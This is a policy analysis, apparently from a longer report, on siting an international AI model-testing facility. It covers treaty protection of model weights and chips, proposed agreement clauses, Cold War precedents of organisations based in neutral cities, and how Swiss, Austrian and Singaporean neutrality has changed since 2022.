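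But model weights are closer to the machine that an inspector examines than to the inspector's notes, because they don't record anything the institution did. The Swiss Host State Act lists archives, documents and correspondence but doesn't mention data. Swiss headquarters agreements often add data media that the organisation owns or possesses. That would probably protect a disk on the premises, but the protection is too uncertain for something this valuable.

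Test results are an easier case, because reports and logs are ordinary documents. But in a 1988 case about the International Tin Council, Britain's House of Lords held that a document lost its protection as part of the council's archives once staff had properly passed it to an outsider. A report sent to an AI company might therefore be used as evidence in court, even though the facility's own copy could not. Inviolability also restrains only the host's authorities, so it doesn't stop another country's spies from stealing model weights.

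If the institution owns its chips, the usual clause on property protects them from seizure. If a company leases them to the facility, the company's creditors or home government may try to get them back. Inviolability also conflicts with export controls. The United States may license chips on condition that its officials can check how the buyer uses them, but officials can't enter an inviolable building without permission. The institution would have to agree in advance to let them in, and China would have to accept the terms.

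Cloud servers are the weakest point. The specialised agencies convention protects an agency's property wherever it is and whoever holds it, but a rented server belongs to the cloud company, and it is unclear whether the data on it counts as the agency's property. A treaty with Switzerland binds only Switzerland, so if the facility kept a backup in Ireland, it would need Ireland's promise too. If the cloud company were American, the CLOUD Act of 2018 could require it to give American investigators data under its control, even from a server abroad.

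Estonia wanted to keep copies of its most important government databases safe from invasion or cyberattack, so in 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to store them in a Luxembourg data centre under Estonian control. People call this a "data embassy", although the ordinary law on embassies doesn't clearly cover it. The treaty makes the server rooms inviolable and protects the equipment and data from search and seizure. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

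Luxembourg has already agreed to treat a room of Estonian servers much like an embassy, which makes their agreement a good precedent for the wording. It is a weaker precedent for the politics, because Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in both the EU and NATO and Estonia stores its own data there, while an AI testing facility would hold the secrets of two rivals.

### Four clauses for a testing facility

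An agreement for such a facility could copy most of its text from existing treaties, but it would need at least four clauses of its own:

1. **Data.** "Archives" include model weights, test questions, logs and results in any form, whether the institution owns them or holds them for others. The host may not copy them, demand passwords or order a contractor to hand them over. The facility may keep copies only in states that have accepted the same duty.
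2. **Equipment.** The institution owns the chips, or the owner waives any right to remove them without notice. Neither the host nor a creditor may seize them. The agreement sets out who may inspect them under an export licence, and how the members will wipe, return or destroy them if the facility closes.
3. **Entry.** Each member submits a list of evaluators and reserves, and the host issues them multi-year visas in advance. It may exclude a person only on clear evidence of a plan to harm its security, given in writing to the institution within days. Sanctions do not count as a reason, and the host must arrange a usable travel route.
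4. **Disputes.** If a party names no arbitrator within, say, ten days, an outside official names one for it. The tribunal can issue urgent orders. If the host shuts out one member's evaluators, all testing stops and the weights stay sealed until they return.

The entry clause uses Hammarskjöld's 1953 standard, and the arbitration clause closes the gap that the United States used in 1988. Neither clause would stop a determined government from refusing entry. The rule that all testing stops might work better, because the host could not help one rival by excluding the other. But a member that disliked an upcoming test could provoke a visa dispute to delay it, so the tribunal would need the power to let testing resume with the reserves.

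The members should also choose a second site in advance. The General Assembly met in Geneva eleven days after voting to go there, but moving a testing facility's chips, power supply and secure rooms could easily take a year or more.

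## Did neutral seats keep organisations working through the Cold War?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to many of the same organisations, some based in neutral countries and others in the United States or allied countries. Most of these organisations lasted, but those in neutral cities also had many walkouts and deadlocks. Surviving documents show that governments often chose neutral cities for reasons other than keeping an organisation working.

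### Why the atomic agency went to Vienna

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the UN in December 1953, and diplomats wrote its statute in Washington and New York. Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro all sought to host the headquarters. David Fischer, who worked for the agency for many years and later wrote its history, gives neutrality much of the credit for Vienna's selection. The city lay between the Western and Soviet spheres of influence, and both sides accepted it. The agency also expected to store large amounts of uranium and plutonium, and a neutral place on the frontier seemed suitable for that.

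American documents show that other politics also mattered. In March 1956 Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the IAEA's headquarters in New York, according to the commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). By late May, Vienna was far ahead, the State Department official C. Burke Elbrick told a superior in *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*. India, the Soviet bloc and many Western European countries supported Vienna. Geneva was the only serious alternative, and Moscow seemed ready to accept it too.

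Vienna and Geneva were both neutral, so neutrality can't explain the choice between them. Elbrick acknowledged that technical facilities and other considerations favoured Geneva, but he thought the United States would probably lose if it opposed Vienna, and would do itself political damage. He expected Austria's ambassador to argue that supporting Vienna would show that Washington still regarded Austria as part of the Western world, and he advised conceding that many of the ambassador's points were valid. This suggests that at least some American officials favoured Vienna partly because they thought Austria was on their side.

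Austria lobbied so hard partly for its own security. Fischer recounts a lunch at which Heinz Haymerle, a senior Austrian diplomat, said that only Mexico had noticed when Austria vanished from the map before the Second World War, and that with an international organisation in Vienna, everyone would notice if it happened again.

These papers are American, so they show Soviet thinking only second-hand. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* describes the choice of Vienna as under-examined, so Soviet archives could still change this account.

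### Six bad years, then a partnership

The IAEA started badly. Eisenhower had hoped that it would shrink the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, but Fischer recalled in *Looking back* that by 1957 the agency had no prospect of soon carrying out this or any of its other main tasks. Almost none of the promised uranium and plutonium came to Vienna, so the agency never needed a store or guards. This removed one of the main reasons for a site on the frontier.

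Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country to run the agency, but the United States insisted on Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman. The Soviet Union had joined despite "complete skepticism" about the agency, according to the National Security Archive (2017). It said it preferred a neutral director but did not force a vote.

The Board of Governors, which took most of the decisions, met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958. It held at least 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for safeguards, the inspections that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official who sometimes attended, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently there than in the UN. The UN had its headquarters in New York, so a neutral seat evidently did little to reduce Cold War tensions on the Board.

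In 1961 the United States switched to supporting a neutral scientist, Sigvard Eklund of Sweden, but by then the Soviets wanted someone closer to their own camp. The members confirmed Eklund by 46 votes to 16. The Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out and announced that he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters.

Two years later the Soviet Union changed its mind about safeguards. Fischer describes a growing fear that nuclear weapons would spread, with France and China joining the nuclear powers and talk of Germany and Italy doing the same. Moscow and Washington both wanted to prevent this, and they led the agency together for most of the next two decades. Observers called this a "superpower condominium", meaning joint rule. The Board cut its main meetings to two a year, each lasting two or three days, and the Soviets supported Eklund for four more terms.

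By the mid-1960s people spoke of a "spirit of Vienna". Russians and Americans, and even Arabs and Israelis, formed friendships that were rare at other UN bodies. Fischer partly credits Austrian hospitality, but also notes that many delegates were scientists who had known each other for years, some since the negotiations in Washington. Vienna had been just as neutral and presumably just as hospitable during the quarrels of 1957 to 1962, so the city can't be the main reason for the improvement.

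The International Atomic Energy Agency's seat in neutral Vienna did not prevent later ruptures either. In September 1982 the United States suspended its participation after the agency's annual conference rejected Israel's credentials. The United States returned the following year.

Still, the superpowers clearly found Vienna convenient. On 20 July 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain jointly asked Austria to host a future organisation to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and Austria agreed within a week, as the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body* reported. The three powers then spent years arguing about inspections. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban with no inspectors, and the organisation never opened.

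### The institute that almost went to France

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) uses mathematical models to study problems such as energy and pollution. It grew out of a 1966 speech in which Lyndon Johnson called for American and Soviet scientists to work together on problems that all advanced societies share. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, described the negotiations in a 1992 talk, and from his account, the neutral seat seems to have been a lucky accident.

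In June 1969 the American and Soviet negotiators, McGeorge Bundy and Jermen Gvishiani, met near Moscow and agreed on an English-speaking institute in Britain with an American director and a Soviet chair. Britain then expelled about a hundred Soviet officials, relations deteriorated sharply, and the British site was abandoned.

France revived the talks by offering Fontainebleau, the former headquarters of NATO's forces in Europe. Raiffa mentions no Soviet objection to the site. But the French would not allow blackboards or computers in the historic rooms, so they offered to build something new in Lyon or Marseille instead. Austria offered a dilapidated palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna.

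Tax law helped Austria compete with France to host the institute. France could exempt the institute from tax only through a treaty, and the United States refused to sign one with East Germany, which it did not recognise. The French suggested a treaty between Poland and Italy that the others could join informally. West Germany objected, then relented when France improved its terms in unrelated trade negotiations. Raiffa started learning French in the summer of 1972, but the institute's council voted that October for Austria, which was not among the twelve founding members listed in IIASA's *Science Diplomacy*. Raiffa recalled this as the council's only real vote.

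The rest of the design gave both superpowers a large say. Each was to pay a third of the budget, and the Soviet Union could in effect veto key decisions. Members also avoided subjects that might cause trouble. The council rejected a summer programme on the law of the sea as too political, and Gvishiani kept population off the early agenda because it would have caused difficulties in Moscow. Three years later a Soviet review criticised the lack of work on population, so Raiffa and Gvishiani slipped it into a project on food.

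The worst strain came in 1982, when the Reagan administration ended government funding and the National Academy of Sciences, which had represented the United States, withdrew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took over the seat and raised money privately.

The institute could make this switch because its members were scientific bodies, which the founders had arranged to get around the East German problem. An ordinary treaty organisation has no obvious way to let a private society take over a government's seat. The American government left despite IIASA's neutral location, but American scientists could stay because of the institute's unusual legal form.

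IIASA's work also continued. The institute says a 1980s water pollution study shaped modern water policy in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union. According to IIASA, Tibor Vasko, who signed the charter for Czechoslovakia, attributed the institute's survival to the founders' ideas of "cooperation and mutual benefit".

### IIASA since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put two IIASA members at war with each other. IIASA's *Pleas for peace* describes a letter in *Nature*, signed by the institute's director general, Albert van Jaarsveld, that opposed cutting all scientific ties with Russia. The letter warned that an institution that loses its standing as a neutral broker never regains it. Van Jaarsveld nonetheless signed a separate statement condemning the invasion.

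A few countries left around this time. IIASA's *Annual report 2022* (2023) attributes their departure to unpredictable politics, above all the war. Russia and Ukraine both stayed, and at the end of 2025 they were among the institute's 19 members, along with the United States, China, Iran and Israel. IIASA (2026) still listed Russia as a member in April 2026, and researchers linked to the institute were still publishing on Russian forests and peat fires that year.

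Money has been a bigger problem than membership. IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows members' contributions falling from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025. Contracts and grants rose enough to make up the difference, but staff still made temporary sacrifices to help balance the budget. The institute ranks disruption from outside financial and political decisions as its greatest risk. China has promised to double its contribution starting in 2026. This will help, but it could also make the institute more dependent on one of the rivals.

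IIASA's annual report also claims that an article in *Nature* described the institute as a "safe zone" for collaboration. But IIASA's earlier summary of the article uses the phrase for areas of research that are valuable to both the United States and China and less exposed to political tension. Research on peat fires would probably fit that description wherever the researchers were based.

### Physicists in Geneva and Dubna

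Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, in 1954. They chose the site for its central location and existing international community as well as for Swiss neutrality. Some people in Geneva thought a nuclear laboratory would endanger that neutrality and forced a referendum in 1953, which they lost by more than two to one.

CERN didn't bring the superpowers together as members. Yugoslavia, the only communist founding member, left in 1961. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, at Dubna near Moscow in 1956. The two laboratories exchanged scientists, and from 1970 ran a joint school for young physicists.

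The most ambitious cooperation took place on Soviet soil. Under an agreement of 1967, CERN supplied equipment for a new accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, and in return its physicists could use what was then the most powerful machine of its kind. They carried on after Soviet tanks entered Prague the following year. Western Europe wanted the beam and the Soviets wanted the equipment, and this seems a better explanation than Geneva's neutrality. (After the 2022 invasion, CERN's members suspended some of this cooperation, as Control Design's *CERN Council furthers response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reported.)

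### The Soviet bloc leaves the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) settled in Geneva in 1948. The League of Nations had run its health work there, and the UN had inherited the League's large building. In February 1949, the Soviet Union announced that it was leaving the WHO, and its Eastern European allies followed. They complained that the organisation spent too much on administration and did too little for countries ruined by the war.

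The WHO's constitution had no procedure for leaving, so the organisation called these countries "inactive" and kept their places open. They began to return in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, and the WHO asked for only a token share of the dues they had missed. This was clever, but an organisation based in Paris or New York could have done the same.

The Soviet Union's return to the WHO helped the organisation eradicate smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the eradication programme at a WHO assembly in Minneapolis in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign from Geneva. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

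### Arms talks and truce inspectors

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki in November 1969. The Soviets preferred Helsinki and the Americans preferred Vienna, so the delegations alternated between the two cities until May 1972. Finland was neutral by policy but had a security treaty with Moscow, and each side was probably more comfortable in the neutral country that was politically closer to it.

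The delegations did much technical work in these cities. But Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke the main deadlock in Washington in May 1971, through a back channel that the chief American negotiator barely knew about. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow. The second round of talks took place mostly in Geneva, and Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty in Vienna in 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later, and the US Senate never ratified the treaty, according to Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators*.

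The Korean armistice of July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in extra troops or new kinds of weapons. The armistice counted any country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command chose Switzerland and Sweden, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

Inspection teams went to five ports of entry on each side. The UN Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of blocking inspections in the North, and South Korea considered them spies and wanted them out of its territory. With two members from each camp, the commission could easily deadlock. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South, and the teams soon withdrew from both sides, ending the port inspections. The commission continued to meet in the demilitarised zone for the rest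 of the Cold War.

Switzerland and Sweden were neutral by almost anyone's standard, but their presence could not make an inspection system work when both sides had reasons to evade it.

### Rivals on aligned soil

The Soviet Union stayed in the UN even though its headquarters were in the United States. It boycotted the Security Council from January 1950 because Taiwan's government still held China's seat. In its absence the Council approved the use of force to defend South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August, after Moscow had learned that it couldn't veto resolutions while absent.

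In 1954 the Soviet Union joined UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, which was based in Paris. NATO also had its headquarters there at the time.

Civil aviation is an even better example, because the Soviets once objected to neutrals. In 1944 they refused to attend the Chicago conference that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), citing the presence of Switzerland, Spain and Portugal, which they considered hostile. They joined in 1970, when their airline was flying to more Western cities, even though ICAO was based in Montreal, in a NATO country. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO investigated, and in May 1984 its members, including the Soviet Union, agreed on a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight.

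Countries also walked out of organisations in both kinds of city:

| Body | Seat | Who left or stopped taking part | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Geneva | Soviet bloc | 1949 to mid-1950s |
| International Labour Organization | Geneva | United States | 1977–80 |
| IAEA | Vienna | United States | 1982–83 |
| UN Security Council | New York | Soviet Union | January–August 1950 |
| UNESCO | Paris | Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia | 1952–54 |
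| UNESCO | Paris | United States, Britain | From 1984 and 1985 until after the Cold War |

The early Soviet-bloc departures look very similar for neutral and allied seats. Communist governments left the WHO in neutral Geneva and UNESCO in allied Paris within a few years of each other, and returned to both after Stalin died. The United States also left organisations in a neutral country and in an ally's capital, mostly over how they were run and how they treated Israel.

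### The seat, the work or the superpowers?

This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of neutral seats. Governments may have put the most contentious organisations in neutral cities, and those organisations would then have had more ruptures than others even if the seat helped. There are too few cases to tell. But something other than the seat must explain why several organisations changed a great deal without moving. The IAEA went from bitter conflict to joint leadership while based in Vienna, and the WHO lost and regained the Soviet bloc while based in Geneva.

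Members' mutual interest in the work is a better explanation than neutral seats for why these organisations kept working. Inferring that interest from the fact that members stayed would be circular, but there is separate evidence for the IAEA, because both superpowers were visibly alarmed by the spread of nuclear weapons and negotiated a treaty against it. Members also had clear reasons to cooperate on smallpox and air safety, since vaccination abroad protected Soviet citizens from imported cases and no airline can fly internationally without common rules.

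Joint control by the superpowers helped in some organisations. At IIASA, each superpower was to pay a third of the budget and fill one of the two top posts. The IAEA worked best when the two governments settled disputes between themselves, and was least effective when the United States imposed its own director. But the WHO did some of its best work without joint control, and equal control did not help the Korean commission, because neither side much wanted its work to succeed. Joint control seems to have been mostly a way for rivals to protect an interest they already shared.

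A neutral seat mattered most when an organisation was being set up. The plan to base IIASA in Britain was dropped after Britain quarrelled with Moscow, before the institute had any staff, and a dispute of that size was much less likely with Austria. The superpowers could also meet in a neutral city without either having to present the venue as a concession. Once an organisation was running, its survival depended far more on whether both sides still wanted what it produced than on its location.

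## How has neutrality changed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland, Austria and Singapore have all imposed sanctions on Russia, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO. The effect on hosting is less clear, because a country's legal status, policy and reputation can change separately. Switzerland and Austria are as neutral in law as they were in 2021, but their policies have moved closer to their neighbours'. Their reputations vary among governments. The best evidence of what governments believe about a host is where they send their negotiators, because they often complain about hosts for effect.

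### Swiss sanctions and Swiss ammunition

On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion, Switzerland adopted the EU's latest sanctions on Russia. According to *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), a press release from the Swiss economic affairs secretariat (SECO), the government froze the assets of listed people and companies. It also imposed financial sanctions on Vladimir Putin, his prime minister and his foreign minister, and barred several people close to Putin from the country. In the same release, the government offered its good offices to help end the war.

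Switzerland's adoption of EU sanctions in 2022 was a real change in its policy towards Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland had mostly just tried to stop people from using it to get round EU sanctions. The change was smaller when compared with Swiss practice generally. The FDFA's *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022) notes that Switzerland had adopted most EU sanctions, in whole or in part, since 1998. The ministry argued that the sanctions were a matter of neutrality policy and did not break neutrality law. It answered "time will tell" when asked whether they would harm Switzerland's good offices.

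Switzerland was much stricter about weapons. Countries that bought Swiss arms needed its permission to pass them on, and in June 2022 the government refused requests from Germany and Denmark to send some to Ukraine. The Danish request was for 22 armoured vehicles, according to SECO's *Ukraine*. Germany asked again in October, for some 12,400 rounds of ammunition for anti-aircraft tanks, and was refused again. The economics ministry's *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022) attributes the second refusal to the rule of equal treatment and to a Swiss law that banned arms for countries at war. Switzerland could still sell parts to European arms companies.

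Germany's vice chancellor, Robert Habeck, said he could not understand Switzerland's policy of withholding the ammunition, and European armies became wary of buying Swiss weapons, as Swissinfo reported. Russia gave Switzerland no visible credit for the policy.

### Russia rejects Switzerland as a protecting power

Ukraine broke off relations with Russia when the invasion began, and many Ukrainians in Russia had no consulate. On 10 August 2022, Switzerland and Ukraine finished negotiating a mandate for Switzerland to represent Ukraine in Moscow. Russia refused it the next day, as Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* reported. Ivan Nechayev, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, said that Switzerland had "lost the status of a neutral state" and could not act as a mediator or representative. DW's *Moscow* (2022) adds that he cited Swiss sanctions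 and Switzerland's support for Ukraine's government.

Russia did not apply this rule consistently. It has kept Switzerland as its protecting power in Georgia, as the FDFA's *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia* (2026) confirms. It could have ended that arrangement years ago if it thought the Swiss unfit to represent anyone. The Georgian mandate is useful to Russia, whereas a Swiss office for Ukrainians in Moscow would mostly have helped Ukraine. The sanctions may have been a convenient reason to refuse an office Russia didn't want anyway.

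In June 2024 Switzerland hosted a peace conference on Ukraine at Bürgenstock, attended by about 90 countries. Switzerland did not invite Russia, which had already said it would not come. China stayed away because it wanted a conference that both Russia and Ukraine accepted. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland's policy of neutrality* presents the event as an example of good offices. That description is generous, since Russia was absent and the agenda drew on Ukraine's peace plan. The conference let many governments discuss nuclear safety, food exports and prisoners, but it did little to show that Switzerland could bring enemies together.

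### The same rules for the United States

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Switzerland applied its neutrality to the United States and stopped issuing licences to export arms there, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026). Existing licences stayed valid because officials judged that they had no bearing on the war. A group of experts also began regularly reviewing exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In March the government refused two American military flights over Switzerland that were connected with the war and allowed three others, according to the FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026).

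Switzerland did not impose sanctions on the United States. A Russian diplomat could fairly call this a double standard, because Switzerland applied neutrality law to both countries but sanctioned only Russia. Swiss officials would presumably reply that Russia's invasion was a much graver breach of international law. Either way, the decision was political, and other governments will try to guess how Switzerland would treat them.

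Despite the refusals, the United States sent a team led by Vice President JD Vance to Bürgenstock in June for talks with Iran, as Yang reported in *US, Iran hold talks at Buergenstock resort in Switzerland* (2026).

### Two Swiss votes

The organisation Pro Switzerland objected to the sanctions on Russia and collected enough signatures to force a national vote on its Neutrality Initiative, which would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. The initiative would have let Switzerland work with a military alliance only if Switzerland was under attack or an attack was imminent. It would also have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on a country at war unless the United Nations had adopted them, although Switzerland could have acted to stop others from evading sanctions.

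The lower house of parliament opposed the neutrality initiative by 128 votes to 60, and only the right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted voters to approve it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects neutrality initiative*. Moscow's praise for the initiative probably hurt its chances. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected it, according to the FDFA. Every canton (Swiss region) voted against it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that voters backed neutrality as the government had practised it since 2022, and that some distrusted the initiative's supporters.

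The vote therefore left the government's doctrine unchanged. Switzerland may train and plan with NATO members without joining the alliance, and it decides on sanctions case by case. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026), Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis argues that neutrality has lasted because governments applied it flexibly.

Two months later, on 29 November, Swiss voters also loosened the rules on arms exports. A majority of 54.3% (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026) approved a law that lets Swiss companies supply 36 partner states, including the United States and Japan, and no longer requires every buyer to ask permission before passing weapons on. The government can still require its consent where this is needed for neutrality or security. The partner states can receive arms even when they are at war, if this is compatible with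 Swiss neutrality, but direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal, according to ABC News' *Swiss voters on track to approve looser arms export rules* (2026).

It is unclear how this fits with the FDFA's 2022 position that a neutral could not let private companies arm only one side, "not even via third states". The new law seems to leave ministers to resolve that contradiction case by case. It could arise in a conflict involving China, which is not a partner state, although several of its potential opponents are.

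### Finland, Sweden and Austria

Finnish opinion swung towards NATO within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Finland and Sweden both applied to join in May 2022. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Neither had a neutrality treaty or a constitutional law like Austria's. They had stayed out of alliances as a matter of policy, and had stopped calling themselves neutral in the old sense after joining the EU in 1995. An institution that expects to stay in one place for thirty years should probably be wary of neutrality that rests on policy alone.

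For short talks the change mattered less, since China still sent its trade negotiators to Stockholm in 2025.

Austria has kept its neutrality, which only a two-thirds majority in parliament could remove from the constitution. A later constitutional provision allows Austria, as an EU member, to take part in the EU's foreign policy, including economic sanctions. It has applied every EU sanctions package against Russia. When the EU decided to pay for weapons for Ukraine, Austria abstained without blocking the decision, and its own contributions went to non-lethal aid.

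The Austrian debate has been quieter than the Swiss one. Chancellor Karl Nehammer said in March 2022 that Austria was neutral and would remain so. The following month he became the first EU leader to visit Putin after the invasion, but the visit had no visible result. Dozens of prominent Austrians then published a letter calling for a serious debate on whether neutrality still made sense. Beate Meinl-Reisinger, who became foreign minister in 2025, has said she is open to debating NATO membership but sees no majority for it. In 2023 Austria and Switzerland signed up to a German-led plan to buy air defences jointly, with a reservation about their neutrality.

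### Singapore's sanctions

Singapore announced sanctions on the same day as Switzerland. It normally applies only sanctions adopted by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. It had last acted without the council more than forty years earlier, after Vietnam invaded Cambodia. This time it banned exports to Russia of military goods and certain electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment, and restricted dealings with four Russian banks.

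Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore was upholding a principle and not taking sides. He argued that a small country can't accept old grievances as a reason for a large neighbour to invade a sovereign state. This defence is sensible, and it gives other governments a rough idea of what would make Singapore act. But it does not reassure a government that is considering an invasion, and Russia put Singapore on its list of "unfriendly" countries in March 2022, along with Switzerland and the whole EU.

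### Did the sanctions ruin their credibility?

The Swiss People's Party and Moscow both say that sanctions ended Switzerland's credibility. They argue that a go-between must be credible to both sides, and that a country that freezes one side's money has joined the other. New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026) quotes Céline Amaudruz, the party's vice-president, as saying in a debate that peace and dialogue depend on credible, perpetual neutrality.

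The Swiss government responds that neutrality law has never required a country to treat both sides equally in its economic policy. This is mostly right, but it is easier to defend for bank accounts than for technology. The equal-treatment rule in the 1907 Hague convention covers restrictions on anything useful to an army, and it would be hard to argue that advanced chips aren't useful to one. A rival can also accept that Switzerland broke no rule and still refuse to trust it.

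The better reply is that the rivals still come. Their record since February 2022 is mixed for Russia and fairly good for everyone else:

| Government | Venues and services it accepted | What it refused or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Iran nuclear talks in Vienna (2022); talks with Ukraine and the United States in Geneva (2026) | Swiss mandate for Ukraine (2022); Syria talks and arms-control meetings in Geneva (2022) |
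| China | Meeting with the US national security adviser in Vienna (2023); talks with the United States in Geneva (2024, 2025); defence ministers' meetings in Singapore (2022, 2024) | Ukraine conference at Bürgenstock (2024); defence ministers' meeting in Singapore (2023) |
| United States | All the talks above to which it was a party | No clear case |
| Iran | Nuclear talks in Vienna (2022); Geneva and Bürgenstock (2026); the Swiss message channel | No clear case |

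Russia's objections to meeting in Geneva did some damage. The UN had planned for the committee discussing a new Syrian constitution to meet there in July 2022. Syria's government, then a Russian ally, would not attend until the UN dealt with Russia's objections to the city, and the committee never met again. The commission that oversaw New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, also used to meet in Geneva. After Russia objected, the two countries agreed to meet in Cairo that November. Russia called off that meeting too, which suggests that the real obstacle was probably the war rather than the city.

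For talks about Ukraine, Russia went instead to Istanbul, Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not joined the sanctions. Turkey is in NATO and its companies had sold armed drones to Ukraine, so Russia evidently objected more to sanctions than to alliances or even arms sales. But when Russia wanted something badly enough, it accepted a host that had imposed sanctions. Putin flew to Alaska in August 2025 to meet Donald Trump, although US sanctions on Russia were among the heaviest, and Russian negotiators were back in Geneva by February 2026.

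In 2023, China would not let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold a formal meeting with his American counterpart in Singapore while US sanctions on Li remained. The United States had imposed them years before he became minister, and the refusal had nothing to do with the host. Li still attended the conference. An AI institution could face the same problem if one rival had blacklisted the other's best evaluators.

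The sanctions seem to have hurt Switzerland's standing with Russia but hardly anywhere else. However, this evidence mostly concerns short meetings. Since 2022, no rival has had to decide whether to put something as valuable as a frontier AI model in any of these countries.

### If the next sanctions are on China

Russia has no AI company near the frontier, so a host that Russia distrusts may still be acceptable to the United States and China. A conflict over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States supplies with arms, would be harder for a host. If China attacked or blockaded the island, the United States would almost certainly impose sanctions and ask its friends to do the same. A neutral host would then have to decide whether to join the sanctions, as it did in February 2022, but this time they would target one of its institution's two most important members.

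Switzerland has come closest to saying what it would do if China invaded Taiwan. Helene Budliger Artieda, the head of SECO, told a Swiss newspaper in 2022 that the country would probably adopt EU sanctions on China in that case. This was an official's expectation, not a government decision. Switzerland does not always follow the EU, and it did not adopt the sanctions that the EU imposed on Chinese officials in 2021 over abuses in Xinjiang. China's ambassador in Bern had warned that relations would suffer if Switzerland adopted them.

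The September vote on the Neutrality Initiative matters more here than the debate over Ukraine might suggest. The initiative would have allowed Switzerland to impose only UN sanctions on a country at war, and China can veto those. China would have had something close to a constitutional guarantee against Swiss sanctions in a war over Taiwan. Swiss voters rejected the initiative and left decisions on sanctions to their government. That is a reasonable choice for Switzerland, but it makes the country a less predictable place for Chinese equipment.

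Austria would have less freedom because it would have to apply any sanctions the EU adopted. It could in principle block them, since the EU adopts sanctions unanimously, but a small member would come under great pressure not to do so alone. No Austrian minister appears to have said publicly how the country would vote.

Singapore's ministers have urged restraint on both sides but do not seem to have committed themselves on sanctions if China attacked Taiwan. The principle they used against Russia, that one sovereign state must not invade another, does not clearly apply. Singapore has a one-China policy and opposes Taiwanese independence, so it could say that Taiwan was not a sovereign state. Its military ties would also complicate its position, because American forces use its bases and it has sent soldiers to train in Taiwan since the 1970s. China might judge Singapore by whether American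 ships sailed from there, whatever Singapore decided about financial sanctions.

It would also be unclear at first whether neutrality law applied, because Switzerland does not recognise Taiwan as a state. If American forces joined the fighting, the law would plainly apply, and Switzerland could refuse arms and overflights to both the United States and China, much as it did to the United States in 2026. A blockade in which nobody fired on an American ship might be worse for a host, because it would have no legal rule to cite and everything it did would look like a political choice.

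Sanctions like those of 2022 could quickly stop an AI testing facility from working. An asset freeze might block China's contribution to the budget, an entry ban might keep out its evaluators, and an export ban might prevent the facility from returning Chinese hardware. A treaty promise to exempt evaluators from sanctions would therefore have to cover money and equipment too. China and the United States should both want that promise, since the next sanctions might be American ones on China or Chinese ones on American companies. Switzerland might hesitate to give it, because its government has just defended its freedom to decide on sanctions case by case in a referendum campaign.

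## Why has the OSCE been paralysed in neutral Vienna?

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has its headquarters in Vienna, and Austria has mostly done what a host should do. It even admitted Russian lawmakers under EU sanctions in 2023. Yet the OSCE stopped making many of its decisions, even though all its members stayed. It had no agreed budget for any year from 2022 to 2025, it lost its largest mission, and in early December 2026 it still had no chair for January 2027.

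The OSCE grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 33 European countries, the United States and Canada agreed to respect sovereignty, borders and human rights, as Swissinfo explains. It took its present name in 1995 and now has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the countries of Central Asia. It observes elections, monitors ceasefires, runs field offices and oversees rules for armies to notify each other of large exercises.

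Ambassadors meet every week in Vienna as the Permanent Council, and foreign ministers meet once a year. One country chairs the OSCE for a year at a time. That country's foreign minister brokers the budget and the main appointments, according to the news site SHR Monitor.

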